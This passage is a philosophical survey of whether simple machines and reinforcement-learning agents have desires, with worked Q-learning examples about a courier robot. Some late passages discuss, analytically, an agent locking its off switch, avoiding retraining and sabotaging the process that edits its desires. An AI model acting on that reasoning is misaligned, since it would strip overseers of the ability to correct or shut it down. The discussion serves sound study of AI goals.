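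It can be unclear what a simple system's desires are about. Dennett points out that the same thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to a different sensor and switch. Nothing inside it is specifically about heat. He imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to find any other job the device could do, and more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about this room's temperature. The courier is closer to the simple thermostat. Its program could run a waterworks where a fast valve sometimes jams and a slow one never does, with the microphone listening to the valve. On Dennett's view, the courier has a desire of sorts, but one with little specific content.

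### Dispositions to act

The most widely held theory identifies desire with a tendency to act. On the simplest version, to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring p about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on this definition, a woman with a stutter would desire to stutter. To avoid this result, the usual version, which Smith holds, says that to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring p about. Someone can have this disposition without acting on it, as when a person craves a mango but can't be bothered to go out for one.

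The philosopher Dennis Stampe gave the counterexample of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and the thought makes her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, but she doesn't want one. A programming error could have the same effect on the courier, making the robot steer towards a wall whenever it predicts a collision with it. By the definition, the robot would then desire collisions. An engineer can see that this is wrong, because the error bypasses the table and the comparison of options. A defender of the definition could therefore require the action to result from comparing options in the normal way, though this is hard to spell out for humans, who have no such table to inspect.

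Warren Quinn's case of a man who turns on radios raises a different doubt about the action-based theory. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, describe him as disposed to switch on every radio he finds, although he doesn't enjoy it, doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in it. Quinn thinks he has no desire to turn them on. In Graham Oddie's version, a demon has put a chip in the man's brain that makes him do it whenever he believes he can. Someone who accepts the theory can say that the man has a very odd desire. This seems more plausible without the chip, since people do have pointless urges.

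Some desires also seem to involve no disposition to act. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, discusses a parent who wants a child to pass her exams on her own. Acting on a disposition to help would prevent what the parent wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall answers that such dispositions can exist even though reasonable people are unlikely to act on them. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns against defining the disposition too loosely in this reply. If it is enough that someone would bring a thing about if she were able to, everyone with a desire has the disposition, and the theory excludes nothing.

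Applied strictly, the action-based theory implies that machines desire less than people usually suppose. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a thermostat that controls air conditioning has no desire about the temperature of the room. If it did, it would try to close the blinds on a sunny day. It desires only to send a signal when its thermometer reaches a certain reading. Even this is generous on the version of the theory that mentions beliefs, because the thermostat has no beliefs about means that could lead it to do anything else. The same paper says that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any human, wants to get the pieces into a winning position but doesn't want to win matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play.

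On this theory, the courier has a desire because it takes whichever route it calculates is more likely to be worthwhile. But the desire is narrower than wanting a fast delivery. A human courier who wanted that would hold the lift door, ask a colleague to carry the parcel or complain about the maintenance. The robot can only choose between the lift and the stairs, so at most it wants to deliver quickly by one of those two routes. A larger set of actions and a better model of the building would widen the desire without changing the utilities.

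### The function of producing action

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed a variant of the theory that replaces dispositions with functions. To desire p is to have a state whose function is to bring p about, whether or not it tends to succeed. The main advantage of this variant is that it explains why the tennis player's belief that she will double fault isn't a desire to do so. The belief causes double faults, but that isn't the function of such beliefs. Likewise, the error that drives the courier into walls isn't a desire to hit them, because it doesn't have that function.

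One objection is that beliefs about what is good may also have the function of moving people to act, in which case the theory can't distinguish them from desires. Another, from Bennett, is that people ascribed desires to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution. He thinks the evidence for a desire is how an animal relates to its surroundings, not how it came to be that way. Millikan could answer that people can recognise something without knowing what makes it what it is, as they recognised water long before chemistry.

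The thermostat's setting has the function of bringing the room to 20 degrees, because manufacturers keep making thermostats that do this. If any such function is enough for a desire, the thermostat has one. Millikan thinks a desire must also combine with beliefs by inference. The courier's table comes much closer to meeting this requirement, and it has the right function if engineers keep copying it because it works. A one-off robot with the same program might have to get its functions from its designer's intentions.

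### Pleasure

Some philosophers think feeling, not action, is essential to desire. On the simplest version of this theory, to desire p is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that p, and displeasure when it seems that not-p. The theory explains the difference between someone who visits a relative because she wants to and someone who goes only out of duty. Both are disposed to go, but only the first looks forward to it.

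In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson supported the theory by imagining beings that can feel but cannot act. They might be delighted by sunshine and miserable in the rain without being disposed to do anything about either. It seems natural to say that they want the sun to shine. Strawson thought some people with neurological injuries might be in a similar position. A defender of the action-based theory could say that such beings only *wish* for sunshine. But their attitude to sunshine is otherwise much like ours, so this looks like a decision to keep the word "desire" for states that lead to action.

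The standard objection is that pleasure is an effect of desire. People usually enjoy a thing because they wanted it, and nothing can be its own cause. Carolyn Morillo argued from neuroscience that pleasure is the activity of the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine and helps produce action. If so, episodes of pleasure could fill the causal role of desires. But rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes, which suggests the system is at most one cause of pleasure.

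People may use "want" for two things. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, uses a distinction from L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood. A *behavioural* desire is being motivated to bring something about, for whatever reason. An *attitudinal* desire involves liking the prospect, which Mogensen understands as a disposition to have positive emotions or similar states towards it. When President George H. W. Bush said that he didn't want to accept some of the Democrats' demands but had to in order to reduce the deficit, he had a behavioural desire to accept them but no attitudinal one. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, similarly separates desires that involve feeling from the goal states that many philosophers conflate with them.

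The 10 that the courier robot assigns to a fast delivery is at best a behavioural desire, because the robot gets no pleasure from one, just as the thermostat gets none from a warm room. A programmer could add a line of code that set a variable called "pleasure" to 1 after each fast delivery, but if nothing else in the robot used the variable, it would only record that the delivery was fast.

### Appearances of the good

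Stampe and Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to *appear* good, which they distinguish from believing that it is good. They think something can seem good to a person without any inference, much as a person can recognise a face without one. Stampe argues that one can consistently say, "I believe it would be good, but it doesn't seem good to me", as someone might about a visit to the dentist, but can't consistently say, "I want it, but it doesn't seem good to me in any way." The radio man also supports this view, because he lacks any sense that turning on radios is good.

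*Value, Reality and Desire*, a review of Oddie's book, compares judging value with judging colour. People usually learn that a rose is red by seeing it, but someone who knows the light is strange can believe it is red because others tell her so, even though it doesn't look red to her. Similarly, someone could believe on good authority that an opera is wonderful and feel no desire to hear it. The comparison explains how someone can hold a belief about value without being motivated by it. This possibility is a problem for theories that identify desires with beliefs about value.

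Animals are the main difficulty. A rat wants to get away from a cat, but it probably doesn't represent anything as good. If rats can have desires without representing anything as good, it is unclear why people couldn't. Oddie could say that the rat has a primitive appearance of value, which consists in being drawn to one place and repelled by another. But then a defender of the action-based theory would have little to disagree with.

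It would also become hard to exclude the courier, whose table ranks a fast delivery above a slow one. But a subject can normally accept or reject an appearance. For example, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. The courier has only one assessment of fast deliveries, so it has no distinction between seeming good and being judged good. A robot with one system that makes quick evaluations and another that can overrule them would be a better candidate. The thermostat is a weaker candidate than either because it doesn't evaluate anything.

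### Directed attention

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a sense of "desire" that is mainly about attention. Someone desires p in this sense if the thought of p keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of p. This fits cravings well. Nora may have decided not to have any more tea today and still keep thinking how pleasant a cup would be.

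Scanlon offered this only as a sufficient condition for desire. It suits active desires better than those that stay in the background for months. It also seems too narrow about what a desire makes people notice. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will notice news about the game and people talking about it, as well as reasons for wanting them to win.

Neither the thermostat nor the courier has a desire of the kind Scanlon describes. The thermostat has nothing to direct its attention to, and the courier processes both routes the same way every time. Some planning programs spend more computing time on promising options, as chess programs do when they search good lines of play more deeply. That resembles attention, but Scanlon's theory also requires the considerations to seem like *reasons*. A program that searches a move more deeply because its score is high doesn't obviously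 treat anything as a reason.

### Learning from reward

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder bases his theory on neuroscience. In his view, to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which actions that lead to rewards become more likely. Action, pleasure and attention are only the usual effects of desire. Schroeder agrees with Morillo that the reward system is the common cause of these effects, but he thinks its output constitutes learning. If "desire" refers to whatever causes the familiar signs of wanting, then desires are what drive that learning.

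The theory also accounts for variation in the signs of desire. A father may do less for his daughter when he is sleepy or in a low mood, but he doesn't care about her any less. If his desire were just a disposition to act, it would seem to weaken at those times. On Schroeder's view, its strength depends on how much learning it drives, so its effects can vary while the desire stays the same.

The drawback of Schroeder's theory is that a creature could have desires with none of their usual signs. It might desire sunny days without enjoying them, missing them or being moved to do anything about them, as long as representations of sunny days drove its learning. Many people find this hard to believe. Schroeder can reply that science often shows that a thing's familiar features aren't essential to it, but his theory still depends on whether "desire" works like the name of a natural kind, such as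 "gold".

On Schroeder's theory, the courier robot has no desires, even though it maximises utility. It represents a fast delivery and assigns it a value, but this doesn't train the robot to do anything, because its program stays the same however its trips turn out. The thermostat has no desires either. A robot much less capable than the courier might have some if it learned from reward.

### Whether desire requires consciousness

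Many people's first objection to saying that the courier wants anything is that there is nothing it is like to be the courier. Their argument is roughly:

1. Only something capable of conscious experience can have desires.
2. A system can maximise expected utility without being capable of conscious experience.
3. So maximising expected utility is not enough for having desires.

The argument allows that conscious machines could have desires. Few people would dispute the second premise for a program as simple as the courier's, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the first.

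Strawson defends the first premise by arguing that only a conscious being's states can be about anything. If he is right, the courier has no credences either, and its "10" isn't about deliveries. The premise also follows from the pleasure-based theory if pleasure has to be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a middle position. According to *AI Wellbeing*, his view implies that a system without experiences could be at most a borderline case of a believer, even if it had the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions.

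One objection to the premise is that people have many desires they aren't conscious of. Mogensen mentions his own desires to take a holiday in the Seychelles and to finish a series of novels, which he rarely thinks about. Such desires can also explain what people notice. Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she likes to try new teas, even if she wasn't thinking about tea when she walked in. If a desire can direct her attention without being conscious, consciousness doesn't seem to be what enables it to do so.

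This shows that a desire can be unconscious, but it doesn't show that something without consciousness can have desires, because all these examples come from people, whose desires can become conscious. Corporations might be better examples. People commonly say that a company wants to enter a market, and some philosophers take this literally without thinking that the company has experiences. But anyone who believes desire requires consciousness will say that only the company's employees have desires, or that talk of what the company wants is shorthand.

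Hulse, Read and Schroeder argue instead that desires can't be elements of consciousness. They say that conscious experiences represent how things are, whereas desires represent how things should be. This argument is weak if a single state can do both, as Millikan thinks intentions do.

List prefers definitions of agency that leave consciousness out, so that whether a system is an agent stays separate from whether it is conscious. This separation makes sense for behavioural desires, which philosophers define by their connection to action. Attitudinal desires seem more likely to require consciousness, since it is natural to think that someone who likes a prospect must feel something. Mogensen disagrees, arguing that emotions and similar states can occur without being conscious. If so, a machine without experiences could have attitudinal desires, although it would need much more than a utility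 function.

### Whether AlphaGo cares about winning

AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that defeated the world's best Go players, plays to win, but few people think it minds losing. *Desire homuncularism* tries to explain why by developing an idea that Dennett took up late in his career, partly from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. *Questioning computationalism* finds a brief sign of this shift in Dennett's review of Deacon's book *Incomplete Nature*. The idea is that real caring requires parts that themselves care in simpler ways. Living cells work to keep themselves going, and an animal's goals develop out of theirs. AlphaGo has no such parts from which its goal of winning could develop.

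One argument for this view compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation goes on pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, whereas a club's aims change as members join or leave, because they are a compromise between what the members want. *Desire homuncularism* concludes that the club's goals are better integrated with its parts. That seems right, but it is less clear that the club therefore cares more about its goals. A club whose aims change with every new member might care less about any of them than a corporation cares about profit. And a parent's love for a child would be no less real if it stayed the same however the parent's cells changed.

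Another argument is that a club's goals are more firmly connected to the world than a profit-seeking corporation's. Someone could fool the corporation by changing the numbers in a spreadsheet, but to fool the club, they would have to deceive each member about something different. This extends Dennett's point about the thermostat with several senses. But it supports having many independent checks, not having parts that care. Engineers could make the courier much harder to fool about whether a delivery was fast by giving it a clock, a camera and a request for the recipient's signature, and none of these would need to want anything.

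*Desire homuncularism* also suggests that a system indifferent to its goals would be easier to shut down safely because it has nothing at stake, but this doesn't follow for a utility maximiser. If the courier could lock its own off switch and calculated that this would lead to more fast deliveries, it would do so, whatever its parts were like. The paper's argument may still explain why people hesitate to say that AlphaGo cares, and it allows that an artificial system could care if its parts were organised in the right way.

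### The verdicts compared

| Theory | Thermostat | Courier robot |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism (Dennett) | Barely | Yes, but with thin content |
| Interpretationism (Davidson) | No | No |
| Disposition to act | At most to send a signal | Yes, within its two routes |
| Function of producing action | Only if inference is unnecessary | Yes, if the table has the right history |
| Pleasure | No | No |
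| Appearance of the good | No | No, unless ranking is enough |
| Directed attention | No | No |
| Reward-based learning | No | No, because it doesn't learn |

Some of these verdicts depend on facts about the machine. For example, the courier's program would not look for a third route if both of its usual ones were closed, and an engineer could show this by closing them. Other such facts are how many kinds of evidence the courier can use, whether its experience changes its behaviour, and why engineers copied its table. Whether a system has conscious experiences is also a matter of fact, although reading the program might not settle it.

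Most of the disagreement about the courier, though, is about what "desire" means. Schroeder and a defender of the action-based theory could read the whole program and agree about every line, including that it compares outcomes, acts on the comparison, and never learns from reward. They would still disagree about whether the courier desires a fast delivery, and no further fact about the robot could settle the matter. If Schroeder is right that the word names a natural kind, research on brains could help to settle it. If people use the word for several different things, as Mogensen's distinction suggests, the courier can have a desire in one sense and lack one in another.

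The choice of sense still matters. Knowing the courier robot's behavioural desires is enough to predict which way it will go, but not to tell whether it can be worse off. According to *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, many philosophers who think that getting what one wants is good for one count only "genuine" desires, to exclude certain compulsions. On that view, a slow delivery might not be bad for the robot, even though its program works to avoid it.

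## Reward, value and policy as candidates for desire

Schroeder's theory identifies desires with whatever drives reward-based learning. By that definition, the courier robot has no desires because it never learns. Many AI agents do learn, and nobody gives them a table of utilities, so if they have desires, something that their training uses or produces must play the role of desires.

### How reinforcement learning works

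A reinforcement learning system observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. Its task is to find a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximises total reward over time.

The reward for an action differs from its value, which is the total reward the system can expect to follow. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas gives the example of making coffee. Only drinking the coffee is rewarding, but grinding the beans has a high value because it leads to the drink.

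Temporal-difference learning estimates values by using later predictions to correct earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday lowers it to 60 per cent. She can already conclude that Monday's figure was probably too high, without waiting until Saturday.

A common version, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After each action it calculates an error:

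R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms add up to the system's new estimate of the action's value, and the last term is its old estimate. The system then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

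Suppose engineers train a new courier robot this way. The three states are the loading bay, the lift hall and the end of the trip. From the loading bay, the robot can leave its parcel at reception, which earns 2 points and ends the trip, or drive to the lift hall, which earns nothing. From the lift hall, it rides up and delivers the parcel to the office, which earns 10 points and ends the trip. γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the robot corrects each estimate by half the error. The table shows its first three trips to the office.

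| Trip | Error for driving to the lift hall | New estimate | Error for riding up | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 + 0 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first trip, the robot learns nothing about driving to the lift hall, because the drive earns no points and leads to a place it doesn't yet value. On the second, some of the credit for the delivery passes back to the drive, raising its estimate to 2.25, which is more than the 2 points available at reception. Over many trips, the two estimates approach 9 and 10. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) uses a similar chain of states to explain how a system can come to prefer an action that earns nothing at the time.

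### Reward

The rule that awards 10 points for the office and 2 for reception seems to describe what the robot wants. Many researchers in the field accept the "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of some reward.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* what the reward hypothesis assumes. If a goal is a set of preferences between outcomes, a reward function can capture it only if those preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a further axiom about time. The most doubtful condition is completeness, which requires that any two outcomes be comparable. Someone may think that happiness can't be compared with justice, or a walk on the beach with a good breakfast, but a reward function has to score them on one scale. This limits which goals designers can express as rewards,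 but the reward could still be the goal of a robot with a simpler task, such as delivering parcels.

A more serious problem is that the reward can be outside the agent. The courier's points might come from a program on an engineer's laptop. When training ends, she can close the laptop and the robot will go on delivering to the office. The reward rule helped to shape the robot, but it is no longer there to cause anything the robot does. Haas describes reward as the researcher's way of communicating what she wants the system to achieve. The system need not want this itself, just as dogs bred for friendliness need not share their breeder's desire that they be friendly.

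Animals, by contrast, generate their own rewards. Haas quotes the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who point out that the taste of an apple is only a sensation until the animal's brain treats it as rewarding. The rule that determines an animal's rewards is therefore inside the animal, and it keeps working for as long as the animal lives. So even if reward underlies human desire, the same need not be true of a machine that gets its rewards from outside and only during training.

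### Value

The value estimates do stay in the robot, and they guide its choices. If an engineer changed the estimate for driving to the lift hall from 9 to 1, the robot would leave its parcels at reception. Haas defends a "valuational" theory, on which an organism desires something if it unconsciously attributes reward or expected value to that thing. The theory covers instrumental desires, which Schroeder's leaves out. If it also applies to machines, the robot wants to reach the lift hall as well as to make the delivery.

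But the robot corrects these estimates when they turn out to be wrong. Suppose the office closes and riding up no longer earns anything. The fully trained robot sets out with estimates of 9 for the drive and 10 for the ride. The first wasted trip lowers the 10 to 5 but leaves the 9 alone, because nothing goes wrong until the robot is upstairs. Over the next four trips, the estimate for the drive falls to 6.75, 4.5, 2.8 and 1.7. It drops below the 2 points for reception only on the last of these, so the robot makes five wasted trips before it switches to reception. Because the robot revises each estimate to fit what happens, the estimate is a belief about future reward by Smith's test.

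Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* compares reinforcement learning with Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner's credences change with the evidence, while the standard for judging their accuracy stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the value estimates change while the reward function stays the same, so the estimates correspond to credences.

Disappointment can change a person's desires too. Someone who eats bad sushi at a restaurant may no longer want to go there. But this is a change in an instrumental desire, and it happens because she has learned something about the restaurant. She still wants good food. The courier has only its estimates, and all of them can be corrected in the same way.

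Carruthers would not take this as a reason to deny that the estimates are desires. He thinks philosophers are wrong to say that desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit. On his account, to desire something is to represent it with some degree of pleasure built in, and pleasure represents adaptive value, roughly how good a thing is for the animal's biological success. A desire can therefore be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. Its role is to contribute to calculations of expected value, and only the resulting intention has a world-to-mind direction of fit.

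The courier robot's estimates fit much of this account. After the office closes, the estimate of 10 for riding up is incorrect. The robot still acts on it, but doesn't try to make it true. To do that, it would have to get the office reopened, as a shopper who has come home without butter goes back for some. So a state can guide action without world-to-mind fit.

The account fits less well when we ask what makes an estimate correct. An animal's rewards can mislead it. An artificial sweetener is rewarding but provides no energy, so an animal could predict its reward perfectly and still overrate the food. The courier's estimates are correct if they predict its points. It has no biological success for the points to misrepresent, so at most the points could fail to serve the engineers' purposes. The courier also has nothing much like an intention. It picks the action with the highest estimate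 and sends it to the motors, without forming a plan to carry out.

Carruthers also allows that a desire includes an automatic urge to act. This urge does have a world-to-mind fit, but it affects decisions only indirectly. A defender of the traditional view could say that the urge is the desire and the evaluation is a belief about how good something would be. The dispute would then be largely about the word "desire".

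Looking for an exact match for desire among reward, value and policy may be a mistake. Hartner (2014) argues in *From desire to subjective value* that subjective value in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, doesn't correspond to anything in the common-sense psychology of belief and desire. Haas suggests that reward and expected value might eventually replace the notion of desire. Those concepts might be enough to explain what the courier does, but people who ask whether a machine wants anything usually also want to know whether it has something in common with them.

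### Policies and habits

Once the courier robot has learned its values, an engineer could record the best action for each state and delete the values. The robot would be left with rules to drive to the lift hall when in the loading bay and to ride up when in the lift hall. It would make the same trips as before, but like the lookup robot, it would have no representation of what the trips were for.

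A policy of this kind resembles a habit. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan describes Phong, who tends to leave the refrigerator door open when he is hungry and in a hurry. He is reliably disposed to do it, but he doesn't want to, and he is annoyed when the milk goes bad. The engineer's list gives the robot dispositions like Phong's, but not the desires that make him annoyed.

Q-learning is not much better at representing what its actions are for. It is "model-free", meaning it doesn't learn to predict which state an action will lead to. Cushman (2013) describes such algorithms as learning whether an action is rewarding without representing what makes it so. The courier's entry for riding up is just a number, which doesn't represent a parcel or an office. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, notes that such a system can learn sequences of actions without searching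 for a route. This is why the courier kept going to the closed office.

Psychologists often identify model-free learning with habit, but Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call important parts of that comparison tenuous, and Collins and Cockburn warn against matching algorithms to mental systems too confidently. The courier shows one difference, since it compares two options and takes the better one while it has its estimates, but makes no comparison when it follows the bare list. A policy can also be more than a list, because a large neural network can compute its next action in any way that training favours, which might include planning.

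### Dretske's theory of action

If training can produce mere habits, it is not obvious that a trained system ever *acts*. The American philosopher Fred Dretske defined action as behaviour that thought governs, and he believed that thought comes to govern behaviour through learning. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output of a system is an action if it comes about in the following way:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
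2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly *because* the state correlates with the feature.

For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds that they taste good, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and it causes the pecking because of what it represents. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with the temperature and turns on the heating, but its manufacturer made that connection, so the thermostat doesn't act. Dennett asked why learning should matter, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Butlin accepts the learning requirement, partly because an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew.

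He thinks, however, that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because AlexNet meets them. AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it received an image and assigned a probability to each category, and the training procedure then used the correct label to adjust the network's connections. Eventually some pattern of activity in the network correlated with pictures of pandas and produced the output "panda", and training preserved the connection because of that correlation. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

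Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet's outputs are not instrumental. Calling one picture a panda doesn't affect which picture comes next, and the training compares each answer only with that picture's correct label. The courier's outputs do affect what happens next, and its learning takes account of this. It learned to drive to the lift hall, for no immediate reward, because of what it could do from there. Butlin therefore proposes that an agent must learn to select its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to bring about some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a series of interactions.

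This condition gives the right answer about AlexNet, but it has surprising consequences. Engineers could record everything the trained courier does and train a second robot on the recordings, in the way AlexNet was trained, to give the same response in each state. The two robots would behave identically, but Butlin says that only the first is an agent. He also says that a program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer is not an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. The original courier robot would therefore not be an agent. An Atari-playing program trained by Q-learning would be one, and would remain one after engineers stopped it from learning, because its outputs would still result from the right kind of process.

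For Butlin, as for Millikan, history matters because it sets a standard of success. Learning preserved the courier's drive to the lift hall because it led to reward, so in a sense the drive fails if it brings no reward. The second robot's training established only one standard, matching the recordings. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one took different actions. By that definition the original courier seems to qualify, since it works out what each route might lead to, while the Q-learner does not. Butlin says that his account of goals isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A system could be an agent in his sense and still have nothing like a desire.

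### Planning towards a goal

Model-based systems learn to predict the results of their actions. R-Max, an example Butlin discusses, keeps one table of the state to expect after each action and another of the reward to expect in each state. It works out the consequences of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action in the best sequence.

Suppose a courier plans this way and updates its tables after every trip. When the office closes, it makes one wasted trip, lowers the entry for the office to 0, and goes to reception next time. The Q-learner took five trips to do the same. If the lift breaks down but the office is still open, the planner can work out a route by the stairs even if it has never delivered anything that way. The Q-learner would have to learn the value of the stairs by trying them.

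*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) argues that systems that search ahead in this way can do something it is reasonable to call acting for reasons. Davidson's account, on which a reason combines a desire with a belief, suggests why. The planner has one entry that makes a delivery to the office worth 10 and another that predicts that the lift leads there. Together they produce the trip, and an engineer can change either without changing the other. The Q-learner's 9 for driving to the lift hall combines how good the delivery is with how the robot can get there, so no part of it corresponds to the desire alone.

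The planner's entry for the office is the best candidate for a desire in any of these systems. It concerns an outcome, and the robot uses it to compare plans. If the parcel isn't at the office, the robot takes it there and leaves the entry as it is, so the entry has something close to a world-to-mind direction of fit.

R-Max complicates this because its reward table is also an estimate. The robot lowered the entry for the closed office when no points arrived, as it would revise a belief about where to find points. If engineers stop the robot from learning, or write in the goal themselves and let it learn only its map of the building, nothing will correct the entry, and the entry will work as the 10 in the original courier's table did. A robot that learned its own map would also depend less on its designers' knowledge than the original courier did, which was Butlin's reason for requiring learning.

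### A system that balances a pole

Schroeder's theory bases desire on learning rather than planning, so different systems count as having desires. Tan applies the theory to an actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions and another predicts how rewarding they will be. The system's task is CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright.

The critic estimates a reward V for each of the two movements, and the actor tends to choose the movement with the higher estimate. The system then calculates the prediction error, r − V, where r is the actual reward. If V is 0.4 and the reward is 1, the error is 0.6, so the system raises its estimate and the actor becomes more likely to make that movement in similar circumstances. A negative error has the opposite effect.

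Tan argues that these quantities represent things and are not just numbers in a calculation. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Tan asks whether the system reliably achieves a result in varied conditions, whether feedback explains why it does so, and whether it uses correlations between its internal states and other things. The trained system keeps the pole up whichever way it leans, it learned to do so from reward, and it depends on the error matching the real gap between prediction and reward. Tan concludes that the system represents rewards and can plausibly have desires.

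The system presumably feels no pleasure, but Tan cites evidence that pleasure isn't necessary. In a 1991 study, heroin addicts in hospital pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get a small dose of morphine that they rated as worthless. They wouldn't do it for saline. The morphine still seems to have been a reward for them, although they got no noticeable enjoyment from it.

The weak point in the argument is what the system is supposed to want. The obvious answer is that it wants the pole to stay up, which on Schroeder's theory requires the system's own representation of the upright pole to drive its learning. But in the usual version of CartPole, the simulator awards a point for each moment the pole stays up, whatever the system represents about the pole. Tan shows that the system registers the reward and learns from it, which is not quite the same as treating an upright pole *as*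 a reward.

An engineer could fix this by having the system calculate its own reward from its estimate of the pole's angle. Representing the pole as upright would then produce the learning signal directly. The theory seems to imply that this small change would give a desire to a system that had none, which would be odd. It also implies that removing the code for learning would remove the desire, even though the cart would go on balancing the pole exactly as before.

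### Whether reward fixes what an agent wants

Sripada's main argument is about moral responsibility, but it depends on a view of desire in which the reward function establishes what matters to the agent, or what it seeks for its own sake. Suppose a system gets 10 points for cheese and none for grapes. It might go for the grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But Sripada argues that if it has accurate values and makes no mistakes, it can only go for the cheese. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because its learning uses the reward function to tell success from failure.

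He considers several ways the agent might escape. It could have a second reward function for choosing the first, but then the second would be fixed in advance. It could have the goal of doing whatever morality requires and work out for itself what that is. But another agent might start with the goal of pursuing its selfish interests, and could reason its way to a moral principle without being moved by it. Bayesian learners with different starting credences tend to agree once they have enough evidence, but more experience won't lead two agents with different reward functions to the same aims.

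In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes imagines an agent that starts with no desires and a "little demon" that edits them. If the agent desires something to the extent of 10 points and that thing brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the agent's desire for whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The demon works by crude rules because it doesn't understand the world or what the desires are about. In a model-based system, the desires correspond to the learned estimates of reward and value, and the demon is the procedure that updates them. The system as a whole maximises reward, but the agent inside it acts on its current desires, which are usually for things other than reward.

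Byrnes uses candy to explain why those desires need not be for reward itself. A child learns early that eating candy predicts a reward. Later she may learn that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. But by then the candy already predicts it accurately, so there is no prediction error left to correct, and she keeps wanting candy rather than the brain signals.

Sripada and Byrnes disagree more about what it means for an agent to know what it is doing than about how learning works. For Sripada, an agent acts knowingly only if its value estimates predict reward correctly. Almost by definition, then, an agent that acts both knowingly and competently pursues reward. Byrnes's agent could know exactly what the demon will reward and still want something else. He says he wouldn't mind if his brain gradually changed his taste in ice cream from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind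 very much if it made him stop loving his children. A parent who resisted such a change would be judging it by what she now cares about, without being mistaken about reward.

Sripada can reply that the parent's love originally came from reward. He has a similar example, in which a boy's innate liking for athletic displays and for time with his father and friends leads him to become attached to the Detroit Lions football team. But where a desire came from doesn't determine what it is a desire for. If the boy grows up to care about the Lions for their own sake, he wants the team to win, and doesn't just want to enjoy his friends' company.

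Sripada also says that every machine learning algorithm needs a fixed objective, for the same reason that reinforcement learning needs a fixed reward function. That seems right, but it undermines the idea that the objective is what matters to the system. AlexNet was trained with a fixed objective, and few people would conclude that correct labels matter to it.

His view is more plausible for people, whose reward systems edit their desires throughout their lives, than for a machine that has stopped learning. If such a machine wants anything, it wants whatever the editing left it wanting. Whether it wants this or reward itself would affect how it responded to news of more training. Suppose the planning courier assigns deliveries to the office a value of 10 and learns that engineers are about to retrain it with 12 points for leaving parcels at reception. If it wanted points, it would welcome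 the change, since reception is closer and would now earn it more points. If it wanted parcels to reach the office, it would have a reason to avoid being retrained. Byrnes expects that an agent that understood its situation would by default try to sabotage the demon, unless the demon had also made it want the editing to continue.

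## Objectives that a network learns in training

The planning courier's engineers could start by checking its reward table to find out what it wants. But most trained agents are neural networks with millions of unlabelled parameters, so researchers have to experiment to find out what goals, if any, training has produced.

### Training objectives and learned objectives

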